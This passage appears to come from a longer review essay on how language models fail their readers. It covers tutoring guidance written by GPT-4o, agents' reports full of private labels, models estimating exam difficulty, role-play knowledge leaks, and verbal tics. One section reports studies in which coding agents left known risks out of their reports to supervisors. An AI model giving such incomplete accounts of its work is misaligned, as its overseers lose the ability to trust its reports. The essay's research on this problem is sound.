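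The participants were 456 adults who had never tutored mathematics. Each read five short chats between a tutor and a pupil in first to fifth grade, and replied to the pupil's mistake. In one chat from the collection, Mike has 4 cookies and eats 3, and the pupil answers that he has 10 left. The original tutor, a novice, called the answer a good try and awarded a point. An expert tutor suggested drawing four cookies and erasing three.

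The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five groups, four of which received guidance beforehand. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring, and the researchers compared the average with the score of an expert's reply to the same mistake.

| Guidance | Points below the expert |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's, written without example chats | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's, from 320 chats, limited to three steps | 0.46 |
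| Three steps from interviews with four expert tutors | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's, from 320 chats, with no limit on steps | −0.09 |

The best guidance from GPT-4o beat the experts' own by about half a point, which was statistically significant. Each of its 320 chats included both a novice's and an expert's reply, so it could compare them. It seems to have described something the interviews had missed.

The advice GPT-4o put into words may have been fairly simple. Its guidance had a 0.82-point advantage over the experts' for caring, but the difference in usefulness wasn't statistically significant. GPT-4o advised people to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60% of their replies opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try". The experts' interview guidance mentioned encouragement only as one option in a long list of strategies. That guidance reads more like a scheme for classifying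 tutors' decisions than advice for a beginner, so the experts might have done better if asked for a page of tips.

Presentation can't be the whole explanation, though, because the guidance GPT-4o wrote without the chats had nine clear steps and did no better than the experts' guidance. The chats helped only when GPT-4o could also choose how many steps to write.

GPT-4o's scores are a reasonable but imperfect guide to quality. Eight experienced tutors rated a sample of replies, and their rankings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's overall (a correlation of 0.71) but less well on usefulness (0.54). Nobody measured whether pupils learned anything from the replies.

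The experiment in which GPT-4o wrote the replies itself gives better evidence that it had extracted knowledge about teaching mathematics. The guidance from the chats scored 0.4 to 0.6 points higher on usefulness than two sets of general teaching tips from university websites, although the overall scores weren't significantly different. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Claude 3 Haiku, a much weaker model, guidance from the chats brought no improvement, so greater capability seems to help with explaining in this case.

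These results are compatible with the false story about carrying, because GPT-4o had 320 examples to read, while Claude 3.5 Haiku had only a sum and its answer. A model can explain a piece of work well without knowing how it was produced, if enough of the work is in the text it can read. For example, Astra worked out for Moshkovitz, from the Unique Games paper, what a central construction was for. The model that wrote the paper could presumably have read it too, so tacit knowledge is a poor excuse for leaving that explanation out.

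## How models misjudge what a reader already knows

After a long job, a model has its work in its context window, but the user has only her own request and the model's last message. If the message relies on anything else, she has to guess what it means or ask.

Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, give a typical example. A user asked Claude Opus 5 how a small model could get better at answering questions about long documents. The agent read ten papers, ran 22 simulated studies and reported that "HyDE is +2.1 on science but -2.2 on legal". It added that this was exactly the weakness R07 had described. R07 was a search tool's label for one of the papers, and the user had never seen the label.

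For a new reader, the passage might go like this:

HyDE is a search method in which a model drafts an imaginary answer and then looks for documents that resemble it. It raised the score by 2.1 points on science documents but lowered it by 2.2 points on legal ones. This fits a warning in [title of the paper] that the method does badly when a question requires an exact match.

An editor who knows the field could have written nearly all of this, but not the paper's title, because only the agent knew which paper R07 referred to.

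Models also correct errors that the reader never saw. After fixing a calculation, a model may write that "the result is 10, not 5" and explain what was wrong with the old method. A new reader will wonder why the document mentions 5. In another case, the description of a program said that only the first of its eight steps worked. Once the rest were finished, the model changed this to say that all eight steps run, which was true but strange to tell a reader who had no reason to doubt it.

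The engineer behind slhck.info describes asking Claude for a corrected version of a report and getting one written for people who had studied the first. In one heading, Claude wrote that a finding was real but that "the Cause and the Lever Were Misstated". A new reader wouldn't know what the first version had said about either. The corrected heading gave the finding and named the lever.

Shorthand can help when people develop it together. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* discusses experiments from the 1960s in which pairs of people described unfamiliar designs to each other over the telephone. The two people in each pair gradually settled on short names for the designs together, which made them faster. But an agent that names its own test runs has nobody to tell it that a name makes no sense.

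Long jobs seem to make the shorthand worse. Ethan Mollick has noticed that Claudish gets denser when many Fable agents work together and repeat one another's phrases, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude agents develop dialect in long tasks* (2026). But slhck.info quotes a reply from after a single turn that begins "This is a real fleet-storm collapse". This doesn't rule out Mollick's explanation, since one turn can include a lot of work with tools, but it shows that the problem can appear early.

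### How often reports fail their readers

According to *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026), industry reports and surveys suggest that difficulty communicating with agents and checking their work often holds users back more than incorrect code does. Until recently, researchers had mainly complaints and anecdotes to show how that communication fails.

Jiang and colleagues measured how well models judge what a reader already knows. They gave eight models the same four projects, two in research and two in business, with a scripted user who sent 15 messages over three sessions. Another model, the judge, then read each of the 480 replies from the user's position. The judge had seen the user's messages and files and the tested model's earlier replies, but none of the work. It listed what the user would need to know to understand the reply, and had to quote a passage that supplied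 each item. A reply failed if any item was missing, if it didn't answer the request, or if it was in the wrong language.

By this measure, 54% of the replies failed, ranging from 30% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 82% for Claude Opus 5. On a separate set of 300 replies, the grading model agreed with the majority of five human readers 82% of the time, about as well as individual readers did.

| What was wrong | Example | Share of failed replies |
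|---|---|---|
| It pointed to material the user hadn't seen | "R03" | 46% |
| It used a label the agent had invented | "crn_hierbm25_L" | 42% |
| It didn't answer the latest request | | 28% |
| It used an established term without explaining it | "CUPED adjustment" | 24% |
| It was in the wrong language | | 7% |

Many replies failed in more than one way. Over half of the invented labels first appeared in something the agent wrote for itself, such as a file or a command. Nearly a quarter came from notes it had made in an earlier session, so an agent can keep using a private name after the job it was invented for has ended.

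Replies that followed at least three rounds of tool use failed 70% of the time, compared with 48% for replies that involved no tools. The two models with the highest failure rates also used tools for the most rounds, which exaggerates this difference, but the difference also appeared within six of the eight models.

A report can also be readable and still leave out too much. For *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,799 questions about what happened during 37 coding tasks, including failed attempts and remaining risks. A model answered 52% of them correctly when it read only the agents' reports and 93% when it could read the full record. The agents themselves answered 94% correctly when asked directly.

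In one task, an agent working on Django, a toolkit for building websites, noticed that users with certain kinds of account might get a server error instead of being logged out if they changed their password and then opened the site on another device. The agent's reports didn't convey this risk. The agent could presumably have described it if its supervisor had asked, but she had no reason to.

Two people examined a sample of the lost information and judged that the reports had mentioned more than half of it, but without enough detail to be useful. One report mentioned a test with a fake version of a database program, but left out that there were two test scripts and what each one did. A mention is enough to remind someone of the scripts if they have already seen them. Adding mentions without detail to the reports made no detectable difference to how many questions a reader could answer.

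### What Mythos Preview wrote about itself

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners, reports the same fault. The model writes densely and refers to context it assumes the user knows and remembers. Some staff liked this and compared it to working with a very competent colleague, while others found the model's statements hard to understand. Its code comments tended to mention details that a reader wouldn't have.

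The model attributed the problem to "modelling a reader who already knows what I know, and that's frequently nobody". It added that it could usually fix this when asked, but kept returning to the same default. Another instance wrote that it seemed to have a richer model of its own mind than earlier models did, and "a thinner model of yours".

These remarks are apt, but they are weak evidence about the cause. Anthropic had given the model access to staff discussions about it and asked it to describe its own habits, so it could have taken the complaint from those discussions and added a plausible explanation. Different instances gave consistent answers, but they had similar material to draw on. Anthropic also warns that the model tends to tell "overly crisp stories" about itself.

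The fault is real, and it persisted after that model. In *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a guide for developers, Anthropic warns that after long work Fable 5 may write in dense shorthand and refer to thinking the user never saw. Anthropic suggests an instruction that includes the line "The vocabulary you built up while working is yours, not theirs".

### Predicting which questions people find hard

A model that explains something has to judge which parts the reader will struggle with. Exam questions are a good way to test this, because examiners know how many students got each one right.

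Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, asked 21 models to estimate the difficulty of more than 4,000 questions from the American medical licensing exam, a Cambridge test of English reading, and the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, a college admission test. The models saw each question with its correct answer. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between each model's ordering of the questions and their real order of difficulty, where 1 means the two orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

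| Model | Medicine | English reading | SAT verbal | SAT mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| All 21 models | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

The average of 0.28 is poor. If difficulty and the estimates both followed a bell curve, a model with that score would pick the harder of two questions about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The stronger models also tended to underestimate how hard the questions were, and the models agreed with one another more than with the students' results.

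In Li and colleagues' study, models that answered more questions correctly generally predicted difficulty better, although the paper concludes that high performance often gets in the way of judging difficulty. GPT-5 fits that conclusion, since it answered the most questions correctly but predicted difficulty less well than GPT-4.1. Across all the models, however, the correlation between the two abilities is about 0.9, going by the averages in the study's tables. Among the 13 models that answered more than 85% correctly, it is about 0.4, which could easily be chance. Weak models are bad at predicting difficulty too, so getting better at solving problems seems to help a lot at first and then perhaps not much.

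The study also has no human raters, so it doesn't show whether the models' estimates are worse than an experienced teacher's. Because every model saw the correct answer, the study can't show how much that affected the estimates.

### Why a perfect record says so little

One might expect a model to judge difficulty from its own experience and rate a question as hard if it often gets such questions wrong. The Rasch model, a standard formula in educational testing, shows why this stops working for a very strong solver. It gives the probability that someone answers a question correctly:

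P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is the person's ability and β is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. If they are equal, the person has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If ability is two units higher than difficulty, the chance is 88%, and if it is two units lower, the chance is 12%.

On an exam of 667 questions, half of them easy (β = −2) and half hard (β = 2), a student with an ability of 0 would get 88% of the easy questions right and 12% of the hard ones, so her results would clearly show which are which. A model with an ability of 8 would get 99.995% of the easy questions right and 99.75% of the hard ones, and would average less than one mistake per exam. It is still about 50 times more likely to get a hard question wrong than an easy one, but it would have to take a great many exams before its results showed the difference.

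Of the third of medical questions that students found hardest, 70.4% were each solved by over 90% of the models. For SAT mathematics the figure was 32.2%. Li and colleagues also treated the 21 models as a class of students and used the Rasch model to estimate each question's difficulty from their mistakes. The estimates had a correlation of only 0.13 with real difficulty in medicine and 0.39 in SAT mathematics.

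The models' difficulty estimates weren't closely tied to their own mistakes either. On average, a model rated a question it had got wrong as harder than one it had got right only 56% of the time. GPT-5 did better, at 67%.

Even when a model answers correctly, its confidence can give some information about how difficult the question is. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, recorded the probability that models gave to the correct option. In the best cases, this probability correlated at 0.33 with real difficulty on the medical licensing exam and 0.39 on an exam for physician assistants, compared with 0.27 on both when they recorded only whether the answer was right.

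Models' mistakes are also more informative on exams that still challenge them. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), which uses a Korean national exam, students' error rates explained 27% of the variation in models' accuracy across questions. This fell to 18% when the models had more computing time for each question.

### Pretending to be a weaker student

Li and colleagues told each model to take the role of a weak, average or strong student when judging the questions. No single role helped reliably, but averaging the judgments across roles raised the mean correlation from 0.28 to 0.35, and GPT-5's from 0.34 to 0.47.

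This improvement doesn't show that the models could imagine other people, because they didn't perform like the students they were told to play. When GPT-5 answered the medical questions as a weak student, its accuracy fell only from 94.6% to 93.9%. Li and colleagues think averaging helped because it smoothed out random variation in the estimates, much as asking one person several times would.

*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) found a similar failure in conversation. Stronger models playing students with a particular misconception corrected themselves after almost any feedback, even feedback about a different mistake. One simulated student corrected itself by pointing out that absolute values can't be negative, which nobody in the conversation had told it.

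Simulated classes have worked better in school mathematics. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models play classes of American pupils with different abilities, and compared their answers to 631 test questions with real pupils' results. The correlations reached 0.75 in fourth grade, 0.76 in eighth and 0.82 in twelfth. Models weaker at mathematics often predicted the results better, apparently because strong ones struggled to make realistic mistakes.

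A weak model doesn't always simulate pupils well. Gemma 2 9B solved 72% of the questions itself and had correlations between 0.61 and 0.74. Qwen3 4B solved 93% and had correlations of about 0.6. But Llama 3.1 8B, which solved 81%, had correlations of only about 0.43, evidently because it got different questions wrong than real pupils do.

Predicting a pupil's mistake may be easier for a model than acting it out. Suppose a car drives somewhere at 30 km/h and returns by the same road at 60 km/h. Many pupils will say its average speed was 45 km/h. The correct answer is 40, because the slower half took twice as long. A model playing the pupil tends to give the correct answer. *HACHIMI-II* (2026) reduces this problem by having the model predict what a particular learner will do instead. The model's knowledge of the correct method is then useful, because predicting that she will average the two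 speeds requires knowing both that method and where she departs from it.

Newer models seem somewhat better at judging difficulty directly. Xiong and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5's ratings correlated at 0.44 with real difficulty on 201 of the medical questions Li and colleagues had used, and at 0.49 on the exam for physician assistants. GPT-5's correlation on the full medical set was 0.36. The improvement isn't certain, because the instructions differed and the margin of error with 201 questions is about 0.1 either way.

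Xiong and colleagues also got better results by asking models which of two questions was harder than by asking for a rating out of 100. For the best of their open models, this raised the correlation in medicine from 0.35 to 0.42. They suggest that a model needs to know how able the students are to give a rating, and the instructions included almost no information about that. If so, the models' ratings were worse partly because they lacked this information, not only because they judged poorly.

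### Characters who know too much

Role-play can test whether a model keeps track of who knows what. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026), models speak for characters in short scenes. In one scene, two mechanics talk in Spanish about a mirror hidden in the warehouse. The model's character can hear them but knows no Spanish. A companion then asks the character what the mechanics said. To stay in character, the model should not reveal what they said, even though it can read the Spanish.

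A model might mention a warehouse by chance, so Zhang gave every scene a twin that differed only in the hidden object and place. The score is how often replies mentioned their own scene's hidden details minus how often they mentioned the twin's, which removes the effect of guessing. A score of 100 points would mean that every reply revealed its own scene's hidden details and none revealed the twin's.

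Eleven open models scored 67 points on average when the character didn't know the language being spoken, and 72 when the character was out of earshot. When asked separately whether the character could hear and understand the speech, most of the models answered correctly. But they still scored only 68 in the scenes where they answered the language question correctly. One character complained, "They're talking about some envelope, but I can't understand a word they're saying", then added that it was something about the parking lot.

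Bigger models didn't necessarily leak less. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the leak score rose from 14 points for the smallest model to 83 for a model about eleven times its size. Small models may leak less only because they process less of the scene. However, five of the six commercial models that Zhang tested scored 9 points or less in every main condition, and still passed on what their characters were entitled to know. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 26 when the scene listed only the languages the character spoke, but this fell to 3 when the model reasoned for longer.

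Two of the six commercial models lost some of that good behaviour when the scene description was rearranged and the instructions were changed, even though who could hear what stayed the same. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from almost 0 to 13. The other four stayed at 1 or below.

Zhang suggests that the open models are copying fiction, where narrators often translate foreign speech for the reader. If so, they picked the wrong convention, and the score overstates how badly they track who knows what. The task is also the reverse of writing a report, because the model has to hold back what it knows instead of supplying what the reader lacks. But both require keeping one's own knowledge separate from someone else's, and the open models often failed even when they could say exactly what the other person did and didn't know.

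### Bias or missing information

People show the curse of knowledge even when they know that the other person lacks the information, as the business students did when they guessed other people's forecasts. But a model that has no information about who will read its report can't tell whether the user watched every step or was away while it worked. If it misjudges what the reader knows for that reason, telling it may be enough to fix the mistake.

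Telling a model who the reader is sometimes works. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), a model explained why a system had recommended an item. It used terms like "collaborative filtering" for readers who knew about such systems, but for ordinary users it avoided jargon and described what the item had in common with things they liked.

Jiang and colleagues tried this with agents' reports. They had the agents write new replies at 256 points in the projects, under different instructions. One version told the agent that the user had seen only her own messages and the agent's earlier replies. The failure rate went from 52% to 50%, a difference that could easily be chance. Another version added a list of what the reply must contain, including a definition of every name the user hadn't seen. The failure rate fell to 43%.

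The agents did hardly any better once they knew what the reader had seen, which suggests that not knowing this isn't the main problem. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the simple notice was in the standing instructions at the start, while the list came just before the agent wrote its reply, when it would be harder to overlook. Given the margin of error, the notice could also have prevented up to 11 failures per hundred replies.

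A lack of information about the reader can't explain the differences between models. All eight had the same projects, the same requests and equally little information about the user, yet their failure rates ranged from 30% to 82%. Nearly two thirds of Claude Opus 5's failed replies contained an invented label, while none of GPT-5.6 Sol's did.

None of these studies shows that models share the human bias, in which people seem to start from their own view and adjust too little. A simpler explanation for the labels is that a model chooses each word partly from what is already in its context. If the paper has been called "R07" for the last forty messages, the model is very likely to call it "R07" again. The model can still write for an outsider when someone lists the requirements. The reason lies partly in its training, which may have involved graders that could see everything the model saw.

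The exam study measures how well models rank questions by difficulty, which is different from the curse of knowledge. A teacher with that bias might think every question is 20 points easier than it is and still rank them all correctly, for a rank correlation of 1. The models averaged 0.28, so overestimating students across the board can't explain the result. They often misjudged which questions were harder. A separate finding, that stronger models tended to rate questions as too easy, is closer to the human bias.

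### Explaining what is obvious

A writer who misjudges what readers will find hard should explain some things too much and others too little, and models do both. When Claude Mythos Preview delegated parts of a job to other agents, Anthropic's staff sometimes saw it explain trivial things at length while leaving out context the agents needed. If the model simply assumed that everyone knew what it knows, one would expect it to leave out context but not to explain trivial things.

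The philosopher Paul Grice described saying too little and saying too much as breaches of the same rule of conversation, which is to give as much information as the listener needs and no more. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026) applies the rule to speakers and listeners who know different things, and notes that some repetition is useful. In a task where people build something from blocks, "put the red one on the blue one you just placed" tells the listener something she knows, that she just placed the blue block, but she needs the reminder to find the right spot. A report can likewise remind the user of her question before answering it, but explaining to a programmer what a file is would only waste her time.

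Excess detail can do harm. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, learners given long, well-structured explanations did no better than those working alone. Excess detail can also hide an omission, because a reader who has just read three pages is likely to assume that they contain everything important.

Developers have tried to curb long explanations. According to the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic has told Claude in its standing instructions to keep answers brief and, when asked to explain something, to give only a high-level summary unless the person requests more depth. This suits someone who knows what to ask next, but it is less helpful to the supervisor of the Django project, because she would have to request more detail about a risk she had never heard of.

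## Verbal tics and hard-to-read sentences

A report can include everything its reader needs and still have irritating or confusing sentences. These are different problems, though people often complain about them together. A reader may be sick of "rather than" by the eighth time she sees it in a paper, even though she understood it every time. Other sentences are puzzling on first reading. In a casual chat, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote, "Sometimes chaos has a 1099; sometimes chaos expects you to remember it independently." A 1099 is a tax form that American businesses send to people they have paid. The sentence apparently means that some unexpected income comes with a form, and some you have to remember to report yourself.

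A phrase is a verbal tic if a writer uses it far more often than other writers do, so counting is enough to find one. Finding out whether a sentence is hard to understand requires testing it on readers, or at least relying on earlier experiments with readers.

### Features that may slow a reader

Clark and colleagues relied on earlier experiments to choose which features to count. These are the main ones, with examples from the models' own text:

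| Feature | Example | Why it may slow a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked nouns | "a horror movie soundtrack generator" | She has to work out which nouns belong together |
| Noun used as a verb | "So yes - calendar it." | She expects a noun and has to reinterpret it |
| Lifeless subject with a verb that usually needs a living one | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail." | The literal meaning fails, so she looks for another |
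| Missing "that" | "a first name he'd never hear anyone use" | Nothing marks the start of the new clause |
| Long gap between linked words | "The guitar sitting in the corner because you're still 'deciding' teaches you…" | She has to remember "guitar" until she reaches "teaches" |
| Rare word pair | "verified red" | She can't predict the next word |

In the last example, from a coding session, Claude Opus 5 wrote that every test "was verified red against the original". Programmers call a failed test red. Opus 5 apparently meant that it had run its new tests on the old code and they had failed, as they should if the old code has a bug. It used the phrase four times in the session.

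Clark and colleagues studied 14 models. Nine were at or near the frontier: four Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.6, and the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five were small open models from the Llama and Olmo families. They collected three kinds of text:

- Twelve of the models chatted about ten everyday topics, such as learning the guitar at 40, while another model played the user.
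- The nine larger models looked for bugs in five real programs and discussed the fixes with a simulated owner.
- All 14 models wrote ten essays on each of seven American school assignments, for example a letter to a principal about phones in class.

A program that analyses grammar then found most of the features. Long sentences tend to have longer gaps between linked words, so Clark and colleagues adjusted for sentence length. Ten chats and five coding sessions per model is a small sample, but collecting all the text cost only about $250, so other researchers could easily repeat the study with a larger one.

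### Into Japanese and back

A model that discusses mortgages will use rarer word pairs than one that discusses dogs, even if both write plainly. To separate the wording from the subject, Clark and colleagues used a program to translate each sentence into Japanese and back into English. "Calendar it", for example, might come back as "put it on your calendar". If a feature becomes less common after the round trip, the model probably chose it over another way of saying the same thing.

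For almost all the frontier and near-frontier models, the original text had more rare word pairs than the translated version in all three settings. The same was largely true of nouns used as verbs, inanimate subjects and clauses with a missing "that". Clauses that kept the "that" were less common in the originals, so the models weren't simply writing more clauses that could take it. They seem to leave out the optional word more often, as the small model did when Clark and colleagues trained it with a length penalty.

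Stacked nouns and long gaps followed the same pattern in chat and coding but not in essays. Clark and colleagues suspect that long exchanges encourage compressed writing, whereas each essay answered a single prompt. The chats and essays also differed in subject and tone, so the length of the exchange may not be the reason.

Translation programs tend to produce common wording, so they would probably remove rare word pairs from a human novelist's prose too. A change after translation therefore isn't enough to show that a model writes strangely. But the program changed the Llama models' text much less than the frontier models' text, so this tendency can't explain the whole effect.

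The Olmo models allow a more controlled comparison, because the Allen Institute for AI publishes the same 7-billion-weight model at several stages of training. The base version has had only pretraining. The Instruct version was also trained to follow instructions, and the Think version writes a reasoning trace before it answers. Translation changed the base version's text little, the Instruct version's text more, and the Think version's text as much as it changed the frontier models' text.

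Model size can't explain the increase, since all three versions have the same number of weights. The most likely cause is something in the later training, although the versions also ran under slightly different conditions. The base model can't follow instructions, so it was given each assignment as the start of a document to continue, and a software bug gave the Think version different standing instructions from the others.

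### Compared with people

All nine larger models used rare word combinations more often than human writers did, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs that normally describe living things. In conversation, most of them also put grammatically linked words further apart, strung more nouns together and left "that" out of more clauses.

This evidence is weaker than it seems because it's hard to find human writing that matches what the models were doing. Clark and colleagues compared the chats with film and television subtitles, which rarely include long explanations of things like how to choose between renting and buying. For coding, they used posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, which are a closer match.

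The two differences that held for all nine models were measured only in essays, because Clark and colleagues had no separate human figures for those features in chat or coding. The human essays were highly rated work by American pupils in grades 6 to 12. In one essay, Kimi K2.5 wrote that "the time objection misunderstands how service actually functions". This counts as a lifeless subject ("objection") with a verb that needs a living one ("misunderstands"). But adults who write arguments professionally often do this too, and a comparison with newspaper columnists might have shown a smaller difference.

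### Whether the sentences confuse anyone

Clark and colleagues showed that models often use features that slowed readers in other experiments. It's a reasonable guess that these features slow readers in model-written text too, but the study didn't test any readers, so the counts don't measure how much they slow people or whether anyone misunderstands.

Some of the sentences they counted are surely easy to read. "Activities they care about" omits "that", and "this process mirrors real-world challenges" uses the noun "mirror" as a verb, but a fluent reader will hardly pause at either. Clark and colleagues note that clauses like the first are less difficult when they are common. A count gives these easy cases the same weight as harder ones like "calendar it".

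Features like these may also matter outside the laboratory. In a 2022 study cited by Clark and colleagues, Martínez, Mollica and Gibson concluded that legal language is hard to understand because of poor writing, not specialised concepts. To test AI text in a similar way, researchers could give some people the original sentences and others a plain paraphrase, then time their reading and ask what the sentences meant.

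Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, analysed more than 84,000 ChatGPT and Gemini conversations about money and health, which American users had agreed to share. They treated it as a sign of trouble when a user repeated or reworded an earlier request, or told the model that its answer was confusing. They then tested whether the model's earlier answers differed in conversations where this happened.

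Short words and sentences, the usual advice for clear writing, were a poor predictor of these signs. Wang and colleagues scored answers with a standard reading-ease formula based on word and sentence length, and the score had no significant relationship with repeated requests. Answers that scored as easier were followed by slightly more complaints of confusion. The formula can't detect many kinds of difficulty. For example, "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" scores about 72 on a scale where 100 is very easy, so it counts as fairly easy reading even though readers have to work out what the metaphor means.

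The odds of a repeated request were about a quarter lower for each additional 100 words in the answer, perhaps because short answers more often failed to answer the question. Among short answers, those with a more varied vocabulary were followed by fewer repeats, but this difference shrank as answers grew longer, and in the conversations about money it disappeared by about 600 words.

Wang and colleagues found that, in conversations about money, longer answers were associated with more confusion when the text was dense and less when it wasn't, which fits the suspicion that compressed prose confuses readers. They measured density as the number of nouns, verbs and adjectives for each grammatical word such as "that" or "of", so leaving out an optional "that" makes a sentence denser. The pattern didn't appear in conversations about health, so it may not be general.

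Users' goals seemed to matter more than most features of the text. The odds that a user would ask for clarification were about 2.6 times as high when they were trying to learn about finance, and about a quarter lower when they only wanted to look something up.

These are all correlations, and people may repeat a request for reasons unrelated to understanding. Users who misunderstand without noticing don't ask for clarification, like the Mandarin speakers who were sure they had understood a phrase. The conversations date from July to October 2025 and include none with Claude, so they can't show whether readers struggle with Claudish.

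### Counting the tics

The most famous tic of the early chatbots was "delve". Kobak and colleagues searched more than 15 million biomedical abstracts, found a sharp rise in hundreds of words like it in 2023 and 2024, and estimated that at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts had been processed with a language model, as Boggia recounts in *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026).

That tic is now fading. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study by the marketing agency Graphite, compared 10,000 human web articles with 90,000 that nine models wrote on the same topics. Eleven well-known tics, including "delve", have weakened by 21% to 50% on average, depending on the model family. GPT-6 Astra uses the well-known tics 29% less often than human writers do, and uses 88% fewer dashes.

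Other tics have taken their place:

- Comparisons of the form "less like a … and more like" are about 105 times as common in Claude Opus 5's articles as in human ones.
- Gemini uses intensifiers such as "absolutely" 13 times as often.
- Astra uses phrases that say what something isn't, such as "rather than" and "not just", 12 times as often.

Druck found nearly 13,000 tics, and 65% of them belonged to only one family of models. Even successive models from the same company differ. GPT-5.6 Sol writes "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, while Astra writes "need not" 17 times as often as Sol.

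A large ratio doesn't necessarily mean that readers see a phrase often. If human writers used a phrase once in two million words, a model that used it 105 times as often would still write it only once in 19,000 words. A smaller ratio for a common phrase like "rather than" could affect readers far more.

How much a model overuses a phrase also depends on what it's writing. Boggia counted emphatic corrections such as "not X but Y" and "This is not a course. It is a journey" in text written by people and by three Claude models.

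| Kind of writing | People, per 10,000 words | Claude models, per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 |
| Informal answers to questions | 8.2 | 1.3 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The models used about twice as many of these corrections in speeches as the human speakers did, who included Lincoln and Jefferson. In essays they used them about as often as John Stuart Mill did in *On Liberty*. Only the differences for speeches and informal answers were statistically significant, and Boggia notes that neither would remain significant after adjusting for the seven kinds of writing tested.

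The table probably understates the models' habit, because real corrections are hard for a program to recognise. When Boggia checked an Italian version of his program by hand, 82% of the corrections it reported in models' text were real, but only 17% of those in human text were. If the English version made the same errors, the models would use about six times as many real corrections as Mill in essays, and most of their shortfall in informal answers would disappear.

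Scientific papers show the clearest change over time. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, counted "rather than" in papers on natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies how computers handle human language. The phrase appeared about once in 7,500 words in 2019 and once in 1,000 words in 2026. "Rather than" and "instead of" together became more than three times as common over the same period. "Instead of" alone became about a third rarer, so part of the rise in "rather than" may come from writers swapping one phrase for the other.

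Many of the 2026 papers were probably written with help from a model. Zamaraeva and colleagues gave models the titles and abstracts of real papers and asked them to write the full text. GPT-6 Sol used "rather than" about once every 500 words. The Claude models used it less than GPT-6 Sol, but still far more often than human authors did in 2019. GPT-4o, from 2024, used it no more often than those human authors.

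### Why a clear phrase annoys people

For most verbal tics there are only counts, but for "rather than", Zamaraeva and colleagues also recorded how readers reacted. Two of them each read the same 1,000 uses without knowing which papers they came from, and marked the ones that annoyed them. They marked 11.5% and 8.3% of the uses in a general sample of 2026 papers, but only 1.6% and none of the uses from 2019.

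The two researchers seldom agreed on which uses were annoying. One marked 91 and the other 66, but they both marked only 19 of the same ones. Even so, a long paper gives each reader many chances to be annoyed. If a paper contains eight uses and each has a one in ten chance of annoying a reader, there is a 57% chance that at least one will. With this kind of calculation, the researchers estimated that, for each of them, about half of the 2026 papers contain at least one annoying use.

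The annoying uses tended to make the rejected option look bad. In "meaningful signals rather than artifacts", for instance, no scientist would want the artifacts. Uses in which authors modestly declined to make a stronger claim, such as "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism", were also rated poorly. In a separate set of about 400 uses, phrases like this annoyed one reader 52% of the time and the other 21%, compared with 9% and 5% for other uses. They made up 28% of the uses by GPT-5.6 Sol in that set, but none of the 40 from 2019.

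*Not X, but When* (2026), a study of the same habit in Mandarin, argues that researchers should ask both how often a model makes a contrast and whether the context calls for one. "A whale is not a fish but a mammal" is useful to a child who thinks whales are fish. If nobody believes the rejected idea, the reader may wonder who does, and the tic can start to harm understanding. This can happen when a model writes "the result is 10, not 5" for someone who has not seen the 5 before.

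### Whether people simply see too much of it

Perhaps the prose is fine and people notice its tics only because they read so much of it. Suppose a columnist uses a favourite phrase once every 5,000 words. If she writes 1,000 words a week, her readers see it about ten times a year, and most will never notice. Someone who reads 10,000 words of model text a day will see an equally frequent phrase more than 700 times a year. That is like reading about 40 novels a year by one author, which would make almost any author's habits obvious.

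Overexposure explains why a habit can bother heavy users but not occasional ones, and why people complain even about phrases that a model uses no more often than a human writer does. It also fits tics that are easy to understand, such as the frequent mentions of goblins that Druck describes in GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, which are charming at first but probably not after dozens of repetitions.

People also start to notice a phrase everywhere once someone has pointed it out. Two other readers tried to guess whether passages came from a person or a model. Both found passages with "rather than" more AI-like, though neither could reliably tell GPT papers from human papers from 2019. So some of the irritation may come from what the phrase suggests about the author.

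But the argument holds only if models use their stock phrases at the same rate as people, and Druck's figures show that for many phrases they don't. A model that uses a phrase 12 times as often as people do would be repetitive even if it wrote only a weekly column.

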